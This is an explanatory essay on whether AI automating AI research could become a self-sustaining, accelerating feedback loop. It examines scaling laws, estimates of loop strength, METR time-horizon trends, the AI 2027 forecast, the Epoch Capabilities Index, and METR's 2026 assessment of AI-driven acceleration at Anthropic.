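Davidson and colleagues run what they call a simple simulation, calibrated to trends in AI progress, in which AI fully automates software research and 5% of the work in other sectors. The model economy reaches infinite size within six years. *Supercharging AI into explosive growth*, a column on the same work by Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, explains that this baseline assumes there are no bottlenecks, and that an economy close to the threshold for explosive growth could take decades to show it.

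The assumption that there are no bottlenecks matters a great deal in a sector where AI does only 5% of the work. If tasks combine in fixed shares, a millionfold rise in AI labour doubles research effort, and further increases can raise it without limit. If tasks combine with the elasticity of 0.61 that Tadepalli uses, the other 95% of tasks limit the gain to 14%, even with unlimited AI labour. Under that assumption, an explosion could not be sustained if automation in the other sectors stayed at 5%.

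Davidson and colleagues find that their result holds despite bottlenecks if tasks are automated fast enough. This condition is close to Tadepalli's condition on capability, extended to sectors where software is a small part of the work. Erdil and Barnett give a reason to expect slower automation in those sectors. They judged that abstract reasoning alone would be enough for six of the 14 tasks in Epoch AI's list of what medical scientists do, and for only one of the five most important. The others involve tasks such as handling toxic materials, preparing tissue samples and running studies.

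They nevertheless expect automation across the whole economy to accelerate growth, perhaps to ten times today's rate or more. The United States spends about 20 times as much on all labour as on labour for research and development, so they think AI would add more by doing ordinary jobs than by doing research, and that the extra output would pay for more machines and chips. They object to the idea of an explosion confined to software. An acceleration through the wider economy would have to wait for factories, power supplies and robots, which take much longer to build than a new model takes to train.

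## How scaling laws constrain the feedback

Extra effective compute speeds up the AI research loop only if it makes AI systems better at research. The best-tested evidence on the effects of compute comes from scaling laws, which are fitted formulas for how a model's error falls as its compute, training data or size grows. They show steeply diminishing returns, though these do not necessarily rule out runaway growth.

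### Formulas for loss

The usual error measure for a language model is its loss, which is how badly, on average, the model predicts the next token (a word or part of one) in unfamiliar text. Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020), in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, found that loss followed a power law in each of three inputs, as long as the others were not scarce:

loss ∝ N^(−0.076), loss ∝ D^(−0.095), loss ∝ X^(−0.05)

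N is the number of parameters, D is the number of training tokens, and X is training compute, split between model size and data to minimize the loss. Ten times as much compute cuts the loss by 11%, and halving the loss takes about a million times as much compute.

Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, trained more than 400 models and fitted a formula with a floor:

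loss = 1.69 + 406/N^0.34 + 411/D^0.28

The floor of 1.69 is the loss that would remain with an unlimited model and unlimited data, since nobody can predict text perfectly. Training compute X is roughly proportional to N·D, so a developer with a fixed budget has to trade model size N against data D. With the best split, the loss above the floor falls roughly as X^(−0.15). Ten times as much compute removes 30% of the loss above the floor, and halving that loss takes about 90 times as much. Cunningham and colleagues still treat this scaling law as the basic model of pretraining.

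Neither formula includes time, so how fast the loss falls each year depends on how fast developers increase the inputs, which they have done exponentially. Training compute has grown four- to fivefold a year since 2010, and one estimate in the same paper is that better pretraining algorithms triple efficiency each year. Together these raise effective compute 12- to 15-fold a year, which cuts the loss by 12% to 13% under the 2020 law. If compute had instead grown by a fixed amount each year, every further 11% cut would have taken ten times as long as the previous one.

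The formulas therefore give the price of progress in compute. They cannot tell a forecaster how quickly a feedback loop would supply that compute.

### Reinforcement learning and inference

Recent models also use a great deal of compute after pretraining. In reinforcement learning, a model practises tasks and training strengthens whatever behavior earned a good score. Khatri, Madaan and colleagues (2025), in *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs*, fitted the success rate on held-out problems with an S-shaped curve:

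success = floor + (ceiling − floor) / (1 + (M/X)^s)

X is now the compute spent on reinforcement learning, M is the compute at which the success rate is halfway between floor and ceiling, and s sets how steeply the rate rises. If the floor is 20%, the ceiling 60% and s is 1, the success rate is 40% at M, 56% at ten times M and 59.6% at a hundred times M. At high compute, the gap to the ceiling shrinks as a power law, much as the loss does in pretraining. The ceiling applies to one training method on one set of problems, so it does not show that research ability has a ceiling. Cunningham and colleagues note that scaling laws for reinforcement learning remain largely unpublished.

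Inference compute is the compute used to run a trained model. Developers can use more of it to let a model think longer, try a problem many times or work in parallel with copies of itself. In a 2026 experiment described by Cunningham and colleagues, METR researchers measured how much this extra compute helps with AI research. Agents tried to speed up the training of NanoGPT, a small language model that enthusiasts compete to train as fast as possible. Based on interviews with human contributors, their labour cost about $2,500 for each 1% speed-up. The agents found their first improvements more cheaply, but their progress roughly stopped once the run had cost a few thousand dollars. This result comes from a single run, so it is weak evidence about agents in general, but it fits a model in which they quickly exhaust the easy improvements.

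### Ten rounds of factorial growth

Suppose effective compute grows factorially, multiplying by 2, then 3, then 4, until it has risen 3.6 million-fold by round 10. Under the 2020 law the loss is then

(3.6 million)^(−0.05) ≈ 0.47

times its starting level. If effective compute had merely doubled at each step, the loss would have fallen to 0.73. A 7,000-fold difference in compute makes a surprisingly small difference in loss.

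Progress still accelerates across the rounds. The first round cuts the loss by 3.4% and the last by 11%, whereas with steady doubling every round cuts it by 3.4%. Under the 2022 formula, the part of the loss above the floor falls to a tenth of its starting level, so a model that began with a loss of 3.0 would end at about 1.82.

Loss can hide even a hyperbola. If effective compute follows the power law with exponent p and reaches infinity at t*, the loss under the 2020 law is proportional to

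(1 − t/t*)^(0.05/(p − 1))

For p = 1.05, the loss falls linearly over time. Halfway to t*, effective compute has risen about a million-fold and the loss has halved. With the 2022 formula, the excess loss falls linearly at p = 1.15. A steady decline in loss is therefore compatible with runaway growth in effective compute.

A small fall in loss can also make a model much more capable. Suppose a task takes 300 steps, a model has a 1% chance of making a fatal mistake at each step, and this error rate is proportional to the excess loss. The model finishes the task 5% of the time. After the ten factorial rounds, with a tenth of the excess loss remaining, it finishes 74% of the time. Real error rates may not fall in proportion to excess loss, and a model may learn to catch its own mistakes, but success on long tasks is very sensitive to the error rate per step.

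The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which combines many AI benchmarks into one score, gives a more direct comparison. Cunningham and colleagues use a slope of about 15 ECI points for each tenfold increase in training compute. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points above Claude 3.7 Sonnet, released in February 2025. On that slope, the difference corresponds to a 12-fold increase in effective compute, which would cut the loss by only 12% under the 2020 law. Over the same range of capability, estimates of how much Claude speeds up engineers rose from roughly no speedup to a self-reported factor of four.

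Lower loss need not have economic value, however, as the AI researcher Nathan Lambert argues in Interconnects' *Lossy self-improvement*. He points to a long-standing gap between models that are more accurate on paper and models that people find more productive. AI agents can already reduce a model's loss, but Lambert thinks the best researchers do the harder job of making many improvements work together. Progress measured by loss could therefore overstate progress in research ability as easily as understate it.

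### How research ability rises with effective compute

For the feedback loop, the useful scaling law would relate effective compute to research effort. Suppose research effort rises as a power θ of effective compute, so that a 1% rise in effective compute adds θ% to effort. On fixed hardware, Jones's equation for ideas then gives

p = 1 + λθ − β

and the loop accelerates when λθ is above β, or equivalently when θ is above 1/r. With λ at 0.6 and β at 0.5, θ has to be above 0.83.

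The simplest version of the loop has θ = 1, because doubling efficiency doubles the number of AI researchers that can run. θ could be higher if better algorithms also make each researcher more capable. Davidson and Houlden's adjustment for capability, which doubled their estimate of r, is equivalent to setting θ to about 2. Duplicated ideas, slow review and tasks that AI cannot do would all lower θ. Lambert expects these losses to be large, because many similar agents draw on the same range of solutions and few people could devise 300 useful tasks for agents every day.

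A power law may also be the wrong shape. If research effort rises only as the logarithm of effective compute, each tenfold increase adds the same amount. Measure effective compute, X, in units of the smallest amount that does any useful research. The growth rate of A is then proportional to

(log X)^λ · A^(−β)

On fixed hardware, X and A rise in proportion. At first the logarithm can rise faster than the second factor falls, so growth accelerates. But for any β above zero, the second factor eventually falls faster, and growth becomes slower than exponential. The growth rate peaks when X reaches e^r.

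| r | Effective compute at which growth stops accelerating |
|---|---|
| 1.2 | 3.3 units |
| 3 | 20 units |
| 10 | 22,000 units |

For the values of r that forecasters consider likely, the peak comes almost immediately. If ideas never got harder to find (β = 0), the loop would stay super-exponential even with logarithmic effort. In that case, with λ = 0.6, log A would grow as the 2.5th power of time, but A would stay finite at every date.

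Over a short range, a logarithmic curve looks like a power law with a small θ, so a single measurement of θ cannot distinguish them.

In a post from about 2018 on the blog of CITP, Princeton University's technology policy centre, a writer who had studied complexity theory called it "very plausible" that designing machines has diminishing returns, as chess does. That would undermine Good's claim that an intelligence explosion must follow. But whether chess shows diminishing returns depends on how skill is measured, because steady gains in Elo points are also exponential gains in the odds of winning.

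The same ambiguity affects the ECI, which rises roughly with the logarithm of compute. If each ECI point adds a fixed amount to research effort, effort rises logarithmically with compute and the feedback loop soon slows. If each point raises effort by a fixed percentage, effort follows a power law in compute, with θ equal to about 6.5 times that percentage. Forecasters therefore need evidence of how much research productivity changes per ECI point, at several capability levels.

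Experiments on this have barely begun. *Recursive self-improvement of AI research agents* (2026) reports an "ignition test" of whether an agent produced by self-improvement runs the process better than the agent that created it. Both arms started from the same agent and differed only in which agent directed the improvements, the human-designed original or the product of an earlier self-improvement run. Each arm had three runs of 50 steps. Results varied too much between runs to show that either was better, although the self-improved agent was not obviously worse. A positive result would have shown that gains in ability can carry over into self-improvement, but the effect would still have had to exceed the rise in difficulty.

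### The loop as a product of elasticities

Cunningham and colleagues break θ into two links that researchers can measure separately. Better algorithms raise AI capability, and higher capability raises research effort. Because elasticities along a chain multiply, the condition for self-sustaining acceleration is

r × (effort's response to capability) × (capability's response to efficiency) > 1

The left side is the strength of the loop and equals rθ, so its threshold is the same as in the equation above. If any link is close to zero, the loop is weak however strong the others are.

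The calibration sets r at 1. It assumes that algorithmic efficiency triples each year and that research effort, counting both staff and experimental compute, triples too. To estimate how capability responds to efficiency, it uses the ECI's relationship with training compute, in which a 1% increase in compute adds about 0.065 points. This assumes that gains in algorithmic efficiency and gains in training compute are interchangeable.

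The unknown link is how strongly research effort responds to capability. With the other two links fixed, the loop keeps accelerating on its own only if one extra ECI point raises research effort by at least 15%. Claude Opus 4.8 scores one point higher than Opus 4.7, so Anthropic would meet this condition if switching to the newer model made its research 15% more productive.

Their rough estimate of the actual figure uses the 16 points between Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Opus 4.8, and assumes that Claude gave engineers no speed-up at the start and a fourfold one at the end. The fourfold figure comes from a survey of Anthropic's engineers about Claude Mythos Preview, a model from April 2026. Spread evenly over the 16 points, it gives about 9% per point. The loop then has a strength of about 0.56, a little over half of what self-sustaining acceleration needs. Reaching that threshold would require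 about a 12-fold speed-up over the same 16 points.

They consider the fourfold figure very likely too high. It also describes only human tasks, and research needs experiments too. If labour and experimental compute each supplied half the research input, a fourfold gain in labour would only double research effort, and the strength of the loop would be 0.28.

Other inputs could move the result the other way. Estimates of algorithmic progress range widely, and each implies a different r if research effort triples every year:

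| Yearly rise in algorithmic efficiency | What the estimate covers | r | Extra research effort needed per ECI point |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.5-fold | pretraining at frontier scale | 0.83 | 18% |
| 3-fold | pretraining | 1 | 15% |
| 3.5-fold | all stages of development | 1.1 | 13% |
| 10-fold | all stages of development | 2.1 | 7% |

With the tenfold estimate, even 9% per point would be enough. But effort may be growing much faster than threefold. In July 2026 OpenAI reported that the share of its research compute going to internal coding agents had grown 100-fold in six months. Counting that as research effort would lower r and raise the requirement again. An average of 9% puts the loop below the threshold on the central assumptions, but given these uncertainties it is not good evidence that the loop is actually below it.

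An average over 16 points also hides any recent change. As a made-up example, suppose the speed-up rose from 1 to 2 over the first 12 points and from 2 to 4 over the last four. The average would still be 9% per point, but the rate would be 6% in the first stretch and 19% in the second, so the loop would already have crossed the threshold. Cunningham and colleagues do expect the response to be rising, since moving from GPT-4 to GPT-5 helped research far more than moving from GPT-1 to GPT-2. Anthropic's comparisons of research decisions also suggest a rising response, with Claude models released in 2025 beating human researchers half the time and Mythos Preview beating them 64% of the time.

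The contribution of AI agents to research can also be estimated from the share of a company's research budget spent on running them, if the company chooses the cheapest mix of inputs. A 2023 study of the trade-off between training and inference implies that one ECI point is equivalent to between 16% and 35% more inference compute. At 35%, agents would have to account for just over half of all research spending before one more point added 15% to research effort. At 16%, even a budget spent entirely on agents would fall slightly short. Nobody outside the companies knows the real share, and the trade-off figures come from two separate studies of older models.

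The calibration also leaves out a second loop, in which better algorithms let the same chips run more AI researchers. With a core loop of 0.56, the second loop would have to add 0.44 to bring the total to 1. In the NanoGPT experiment, more agent time soon stopped producing better algorithms, which suggests that this loop is weak at present. In their note for METR, Whitfill and Cunningham describe the whole calibration as very loose and a first draft.

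### Links that weaken as efficiency rises

Gundlach and colleagues' finding that many algorithmic gains depend on scale casts doubt on the assumption, which scaling laws encourage, that better algorithms are a perfect substitute for more chips. Cunningham and colleagues show how much this assumption could matter with an extreme alternative, in which capability equals min(A, T)·T, where A is algorithmic efficiency and T is training compute. If T stays at 100 while A rises from 10 to 100, capability rises tenfold, from 1,000 to 10,000. Beyond that, further improvements in A add nothing until the developer has more compute, so a feedback loop on fixed hardware would stall.

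They also give a reason the historical pattern may not persist. Researchers may have found algorithms that work best at large scale because they expected to have more compute each year. If compute stopped growing, they would have more reason to look, as academic laboratories already do, for algorithms that make better use of small training runs.

Bottlenecks can also arise among the algorithms themselves. If AI makes one of two equally costly steps in training 1,000 times as efficient, the total cost falls by only about half. Some components also have little room to improve. Code that already uses half of a chip's theoretical capacity can at most double in speed. Either limit would make the acceleration temporary rather than self-sustaining.

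The feedback loop may require a narrower set of abilities than the economy does. Optimising an algorithm is easy to check and suits training by trial and error, while many practical jobs depend on scarce data or on judgments that nobody can score quickly. Cunningham and colleagues therefore distinguish narrow capability, which feeds back into AI research, from broad capability, which raises economic output. Only narrow capability has to respond strongly for algorithmic efficiency to accelerate.

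Whether broad capability also accelerates depends on how its response to efficiency changes. Suppose efficiency is accelerating because the pace of algorithmic progress rises by 1.1% for each 1% rise in efficiency. If the same 1% rise also weakens broad capability's response to efficiency by 0.2%, the total for broad capability is 1.1 − 0.2 = 0.9, which is below the threshold of 1 needed for acceleration. AI systems would get better at improving algorithms at an ever faster rate, while their progress in most other work slowed in percentage terms. This gap might not last, because a narrow system could still discover a way of learning that spreads to everything else.

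### Naam's estimate that the loop is far too weak

The futurist Ramez Naam is more pessimistic, estimating in *Where’s the “intelligence explosion”?* (2026) that the loop would have to be "roughly 5–10× stronger to sustain itself, let alone run away." Naam still expects very fast progress by the standards of other technologies, asks for better data and accepts that forecasters have repeatedly underestimated AI.

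The argument draws on the model that Cunningham and colleagues built, whose own central numbers put the loop less than a factor of two below the threshold. In that model, the size of the shortfall depends heavily on how much research effort has risen with capability:

| Rise in research effort over 16 ECI points | Strength of the loop | How many times stronger it must be |
|---|---|---|
| 1.3-fold | 0.11 | 9.4 |
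| 1.4-fold | 0.14 | 7.3 |
| 2-fold | 0.28 | 3.6 |
| 4-fold | 0.56 | 1.8 |

A shortfall of 5 to 10 corresponds to a rise in effort of between 1.3-fold and 1.6-fold. Such a small rise is plausible, since a METR survey of technical workers in early 2026 found self-reported productivity gains of 1.4 to 2 times, and the gain in research effort would be smaller if experiments limit the work. The higher figure of four comes from engineers at the company with some of the most capable models, who may benefit more than other workers and may also overstate the benefit. Naam's range is therefore a defensible estimate of the average response, but it has the same weakness as the 9% figure if the response has been rising.

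*Does it really matter if there's an intelligence explosion?* (Smith, 2026) summarises Naam's evidence. OpenAI's data show AI automating only short pieces of the research process. Diminishing returns mean that each gain in capability should speed up research by less, and that keeping up the pace takes exponentially more compute and money. Naam also saw no sign in September that the rate of progress was accelerating. The economists Luis Garicano and Alex Imas make a related case from research spending. They find that AI progress has sped up but that each unit of it costs more than the last, and their own model suggests that ideas are getting harder to find.

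This evidence looks stronger or weaker depending partly on the axes. When ECI points are plotted against compute, returns diminish sharply, because each additional point takes about 17% more effective compute. When e^ECI is plotted instead, the same data show steeply increasing returns, with capability multiplying about three million-fold for each tenfold rise in compute. Neither graph is enough to draw conclusions about the feedback loop. Cunningham and colleagues point out that the choice of scale cancels when the links in the loop are multiplied together, because a scale that makes capability respond more strongly to efficiency also makes research effort respond less strongly to capability.

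The compute needed per point would also rise on the first graph during an explosion. Even on a hyperbola, every extra point would need 17% more effective compute, but the points would arrive faster because the loop would supply compute faster than the requirement rose. The rising requirement therefore rules out steady progress on constant inputs, which nobody in this debate expects, but it doesn't settle how λθ compares with β. Garicano and Imas's estimate that ideas are getting harder to find bears on that comparison more directly, but it establishes only that β is above zero.

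Naam's evidence on automation is harder to answer by changing the axes. If AI handles only short pieces of research, people still set the pace of the rest. The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel replies, in a passage Smith quotes, that mathematics looked much the same until recently. In 2023 models could not reliably add four-digit numbers, and in 2026 one solved a Millennium Prize problem in 88 hours. Patel expects AI research to follow because its results can also be checked and it rewards persistence and combining ideas from neighbouring fields. The comparison is strongest for the narrow capabilities that contribute to the feedback loop, and weaker where checking an idea requires a frontier-sized training run, because checking a proof requires nothing similar.

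METR's November 2026 assessment of Anthropic challenges the claim that progress had not accelerated. According to Smith, METR concluded that faster growth in training compute did not cause Anthropic's acceleration in late 2025, and guessed that AI accounted for perhaps 80% of the current acceleration. The assessment uses Anthropic's internal capability index and unpublished data, so outsiders cannot check it. If it is right, research effort at Anthropic now responds much more strongly to capability than the low end of Naam's range implies. However, AI can speed up research considerably while the loop remains below the threshold.

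## Whether measured AI progress is curving upward

METR's finding that progress has sped up at Anthropic would support the super-exponential models if the speed-up is still growing. Checking this requires a measure of capability, and the choice of measure can affect whether progress appears to curve upward.

### What survives a change of scale

When a chess program's Elo rating rises steadily, its odds of beating a fixed opponent rise exponentially, because every additional 400 points multiply those odds by ten.

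A time horizon, which measures task length, can reach infinity while another measure of the same progress stays finite. For example, if a system has the same chance of a fatal mistake in every minute of work, reducing that chance to zero makes its time horizon infinite, even though the chance itself has fallen by a finite amount.

| 50% time horizon | Chance of getting through each minute |
|---|---|
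| 1 hour | 98.9% |
| 10 hours | 99.88% |
| 100 hours | 99.988% |
| no limit | 100% |

Increasing a system's time horizon from 100 hours to infinity raises its reliability per minute by only about a hundredth of a percentage point. A curve that reaches infinity on a given date still does so on that date when plotted as a logarithm, but it cannot reach infinity on a scale with a maximum, such as reliability per minute.

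Other conclusions hold on any reasonable scale. If one laboratory takes two years to get from GPT-4's level to GPT-5's and another takes one year, the second is twice as fast in any units, because both cover the same range. A sudden break in a trend also shows up on every such scale. A smooth change of scale stretches the chart equally just before and just after the break, so a slope that doubles overnight on one scale doubles on the others too.

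A gradual bend is less secure, because it can appear or disappear if the size of a point on the scale changes steadily towards the top. The claim that a company improved twice as fast this year as last year has the same problem, since the two years cover different ranges of capability and a point near the top of the scale may be easier or harder to gain than one lower down.

### METR's time horizons

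The best-known series is METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*. METR pays skilled professionals to attempt tasks in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and records how long their successful attempts take. It runs AI agents on the same tasks, fits a curve relating each agent's success rate to how long the tasks take humans, and finds the task length at which that rate is 50% or 80%.

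The 50% and 80% horizons can be far apart. Todd's *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* gives Claude Opus 4.6 a 50% horizon of 14 hours and an 80% horizon of one hour. If mistakes were equally likely in every minute, the 80% horizon would be about a third of the 50% horizon. Length is only part of what makes a task hard. On tasks that take people between 90 minutes and 3 hours, GPT-5 always succeeds at about a third, always fails at another third, and gets mixed results on the rest.

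In March 2025, METR reported that the time horizon of the best models had doubled about every seven months since 2019. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) expanded the test from 170 to 228 tasks and re-estimated the trend.

| Period | Doubling time, original tasks | Doubling time, revised tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Since 2019 | 196 days | 196 days |
| Since 2023 | 165 days | 131 days |
| Since 2024 | 109 days | 89 days |

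Both sets of tasks show faster growth in later years. The size of the acceleration is less certain, since changing the tasks alone cut the estimated doubling time since 2023 by a fifth. *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* (Greenblatt, 2025) found a similar pattern with the original tasks, with doubling times of about 210 days historically, 185 days in 2024 and 135 days in 2025.

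If the doubling time had kept falling, it should now be well below 89 days. In November 2026, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues published an update for METR with much longer tasks, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*. Faisal (2026) reports in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* that models such as GPT-6 Astra can now finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that the horizon doubles roughly every 3.6 months, or 110 days. The tasks differ too much for an exact comparison with the earlier figures, but the update looks like a faster exponential and gives no sign that the doubling time is still shrinking.

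The update also included work that requires judgment. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, and its staff considered none of them useful. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. The steady exponential therefore describes tasks whose results a computer can check, which are also the tasks best suited to reinforcement learning.

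Until this update, the test was least reliable on the longest tasks, where an acceleration would show first. METR considered measurements above 16 hours unreliable, and the best models had reached that range by May 2026. Of the 31 tasks longer than eight hours, METR had timed people on only five and estimated how long the others would take. Even for Claude Opus 4.5, with a horizon of about five hours, the confidence interval ran from under three hours to twelve.

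The trend in METR's time horizons is more reliable than the individual horizons. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler (2026) reran the analysis allowing for uncertainty in how long the tasks take humans. Doubling times changed by less than 10% in every variation, though the horizons could be wrong by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. An error that doubles every horizon does not change the doubling time, but an error that grows with task length does. Such an error could arise if METR recruited stronger people for the harder tasks, which ErnestScribbler could not test.

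Some doublings of the time horizon are harder than others. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, estimated how hard tasks of each length are for AI and found that difficulty barely increases between 2 and 30 minutes. A rise from 3 to 30 minutes is therefore much easier than one from 30 minutes to 5 hours. Frontier models crossed this easy range between GPT-4, which had a horizon of about 3.5 minutes, and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which had a horizon of an hour. If the doubling time has stayed the same since then, the underlying ability has been rising faster than before, even though time horizons follow a straight line on a logarithmic chart.

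### The AI 2027 curve

In April 2025 Daniel Kokotajlo, Eli Lifland and colleagues published *AI 2027*, a scenario in which AI takes over AI research within a few years. In the super-exponential version of their forecast, each doubling of the time horizon takes 10% less time than the one before. If the first doubling takes four months, the series is

4 + 3.6 + 3.24 + ... = 4/0.1 = 40 months

| Rise in time horizon | If every doubling takes 4 months | If each takes 10% less time |
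|---|---|---|
| 1,000-fold | 40 months | 26 months |
| million-fold | 80 months | 35 months |
| billion-fold | 120 months | 38 months |
| infinite | never | 40 months |

In the equation dA/dt = kA^p, with A as the time horizon, this corresponds to p of about 1.15.

Todd explains that many people expect such a curve because an AI system that can plan and correct its own errors well enough for tasks that take several weeks should also manage tasks that take several months. A commenter on the essay objects that junior programmers who can build a large feature in a few weeks cannot automatically lead a project that takes years. If long tasks require skills that short ones don't, doublings in task length may not get easier.

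Another weakness of the curve is that the date it reaches infinity depends on the length of the first doubling and the rate at which doublings shrink, but not on the current time horizon. Whether a system can now handle one-second tasks or day-long tasks, its time horizon becomes infinite after 40 months. In a June 2025 critique, the blogger titotal objected that this makes the forecast almost insensitive to what AI can do now. The date also depends heavily on the assumption that each doubling is 10% shorter than the last. If doublings shrink by 5%, the curve reaches infinity after 80 months, and if they shrink by 15%, after 27.

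The historical average cannot distinguish the 10% curve from a steady seven-month doubling, because the first takes 75 months to cover the previous ten doublings and the second takes 70. Telling them apart requires the shape of the path between the endpoints. METR compared the two kinds of curve for models released between 2019 and March 2025, and an exponential fitted much better than a hyperbola.

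Lifland accepted some of titotal's criticisms but defended super-exponential growth as a real possibility. If AI ever matches people on tasks of every length, its time horizon must become infinite on some finite date. This is a good argument that the measure will eventually break down, but it does not show whether the curve should already be bending upward. The group's later AI Futures Model, released around the start of 2026, represents the automation of coding and research in more detail and at first gave later dates than the 2025 forecast. Todd reported in spring 2026 that the model, with Kokotajlo's median settings, put takeoff about two years away.

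Early results fell below the super-exponential curve in *AI 2027*. In August 2025, tdo (2025), in *tdko's Shortform*, posted METR's figures for GPT-5, including an 80% time horizon of 25 minutes. A commenter pointed out that the curve reached four hours by the end of that year. Opus 4.6, released in February 2026, still had an 80% horizon of only about an hour. However, *AI 2027* also forecast the speed of research, and Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, considers the acceleration that METR found at Anthropic to be several months ahead of that timeline.

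### What companies report about their own research

Horizons on real work are much shorter than those extrapolated from METR's chart. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares these extrapolations with data from OpenAI and Google on how AI performs in their own research. The extrapolation puts the best models' 80% horizon at 26.7 hours in September 2026. Naam finds that this is 133 times OpenAI's central estimate and 177 times Google's, which implies real-world horizons of about 12 and 9 minutes.

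Part of this gap may come from differences in the models and tasks. When Naam matches the models, the ratios fall to 33 for OpenAI and 41 for Google. The 26.7-hour figure was also converted from Epoch Capabilities Index scores, not measured by METR. The growth rate matters more than the gap for the shape of the curve, because a constant 33-fold gap would lower the horizon without changing its doubling time. Naam finds that OpenAI's internal horizon also grew far more slowly between June and October than the extrapolation did. These data cover only four months at one company, but they suggest that gains on checkable tasks only partly carry over to everyday research.

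Anthropic's figures show faster change. The company estimates that Claude led 26% of its research and development work in August 2026, up from under 1% in February. Benjamin Todd, quoted by Mowshowitz, extrapolates from this that Claude will lead the company's research by mid-2027 and plausibly approach full automation by the end of that year.

The share of research tasks that AI does is a poor guide to the pace of research until that share is high, because the tasks left to people limit the pace. If AI did 26% of the work instantly and people did the rest unaided, research would be only 1.35 times as fast. The last few percentage points matter most, and they are likely to include work that requires a lot of judgment, where METR found models weakest.

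### The Epoch Capabilities Index

The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) rises roughly with the logarithm of training compute, so a straight-line trend in ECI over time corresponds to exponential growth in effective compute, and an upward curve corresponds to faster-than-exponential growth.

Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) fitted eight curves, including a hyperbola, to each of four measures of capability. It fitted each curve to the earlier part of the data, tested how well the curve predicted scores up to six months ahead, then added another data point and repeated the process. This guards against favoring a flexible curve that fits past data closely but forecasts badly.

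The ECI, time horizons and a mathematics index all showed strong evidence of acceleration. The fourth measure, which gave models unusual machine-learning problems with only five attempts and no outside tools, showed none. Two straight lines best described progress on the first three measures, one for ordinary models and one for "reasoning" models, which work through a problem at length before answering. Reasoning models started higher and improved two to three times as fast.

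This looks like a one-time change in method followed by steady progress at the new rate. But several of the steadily accelerating curves predicted almost as well on individual measures, so Epoch AI could not determine the growth rate precisely. Its data also ended in April 2026, before most of the year's releases.

Epoch AI estimated in September that the best ECI score had been rising by about 14 points a year since September 2024. *The Epoch Brief* of 11 November reported a record score of 174 for Claude Fable 5.2, five points above GPT-6 Astra, and GPT-6.2 Astra roughly matched that record a week later. At the earlier pace, a five-point gain would take about four months. The record is above the trend, but one unusually good generation of models is weak evidence about the trend's future slope.

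Models with similar scores on the index can also differ greatly in useful ability. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, tested six models on tasks from Epoch AI's own work, and none met the standard for employees on any task. Against that standard, GPT-6.2 Astra averaged 65%, 17 points below Fable 5.2, although their ECI scores are similar.

### METR's assessment of Anthropic

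METR researchers worked inside Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October 2026, the first time an outside group had examined an AI laboratory's internal data in detail. Their combined effort equalled about two and a half full-time jobs. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), they held about fifteen interviews and reviewed data on benchmarks, training compute, staffing and AI use. METR took no payment, though Anthropic supplied free use of its models. One team member had declined a job offer from Anthropic, and a colleague without that conflict reviewed this person's work.

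METR examined how fast Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks, for which the main public measure is AECI, Anthropic's version of the ECI. METR estimates that AECI scores have grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as they did between March 2024 and October 2025, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Overall, METR judges that progress has sped up by a factor of about two, though it would not be surprised by a factor of 1.3 or 3.

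The estimate depends on which models are included. Alternative analyses give values from 1.1 to 2.9, and including models from all developers gives 1.4. METR suggests that Anthropic's earlier scores may have understated its models' abilities, or that Anthropic may tune its models to benchmarks less than other companies do. If the earlier scores were too low, part of the apparent acceleration was scores catching up with the models' actual abilities. In the other direction, Mowshowitz notes that adding recent internal models raised the estimate from about 1.7 to 1.9. The scores of public models alone could fit a single jump with no lasting change in pace.

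That jump came with Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026. *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two* estimates from a chart that AECI rose from about 153 to 161 in two months, a gain that had previously taken about six months. Todd thought at the time that the most likely explanations were chance, catching up, or an unusually large training run. METR has since concluded with confidence that faster growth in training compute did not cause the acceleration, which weakens the training-run explanation.

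METR attributes most of the current acceleration, perhaps 80%, to AI. If the pace is 1.9 times the old one, AI contributes 0.72 of the extra 0.9, and progress without AI's help would be about 1.2 times the old pace. METR calls the attribution substantially uncertain and thinks other factors influenced the acceleration in late 2025. Lorica (2026) reports in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that METR also found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year.

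People still do the most important work in AI development. METR found that AI cannot yet make highly significant, fully autonomous contributions to the central parts of model training, although researchers described "signs of life". In a separate evaluation of an early version of Claude Mythos 5.2, METR (2026) thought it unlikely that the model could fully automate AI research.

The public cannot check much of the evidence behind METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). Anthropic had the right to remove any non-public information, and METR disclosed that the company had removed most of the evidence METR found most informative, including estimates of algorithmic progress, details of bottlenecks, and forecasts for future models. Anthropic said it wanted to protect information that could speed up other developers. METR added that much of the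 removed evidence had several plausible interpretations, so publication might not have settled the matter.

Anthropic's own estimate was similar. In August it said in a public document that AI had sped up its research, but not yet by a factor of two. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the private version of the document put the central estimate just below two, and that METR calculated 1.97 from one of the indicators in it. Anthropic thought its estimate was more likely to be too high than too low. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) found it plausible that models from July had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. These estimates agree closely, but they all rely on data from the same company, so an error in its benchmarks or earlier scores could affect all of them.

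### From a doubled pace to a tenfold labour speed-up

Ajeya Cotra, a METR researcher who did not work on the assessment, argues that doubling overall progress requires speeding up researchers about tenfold. She derives this figure in three steps in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026).

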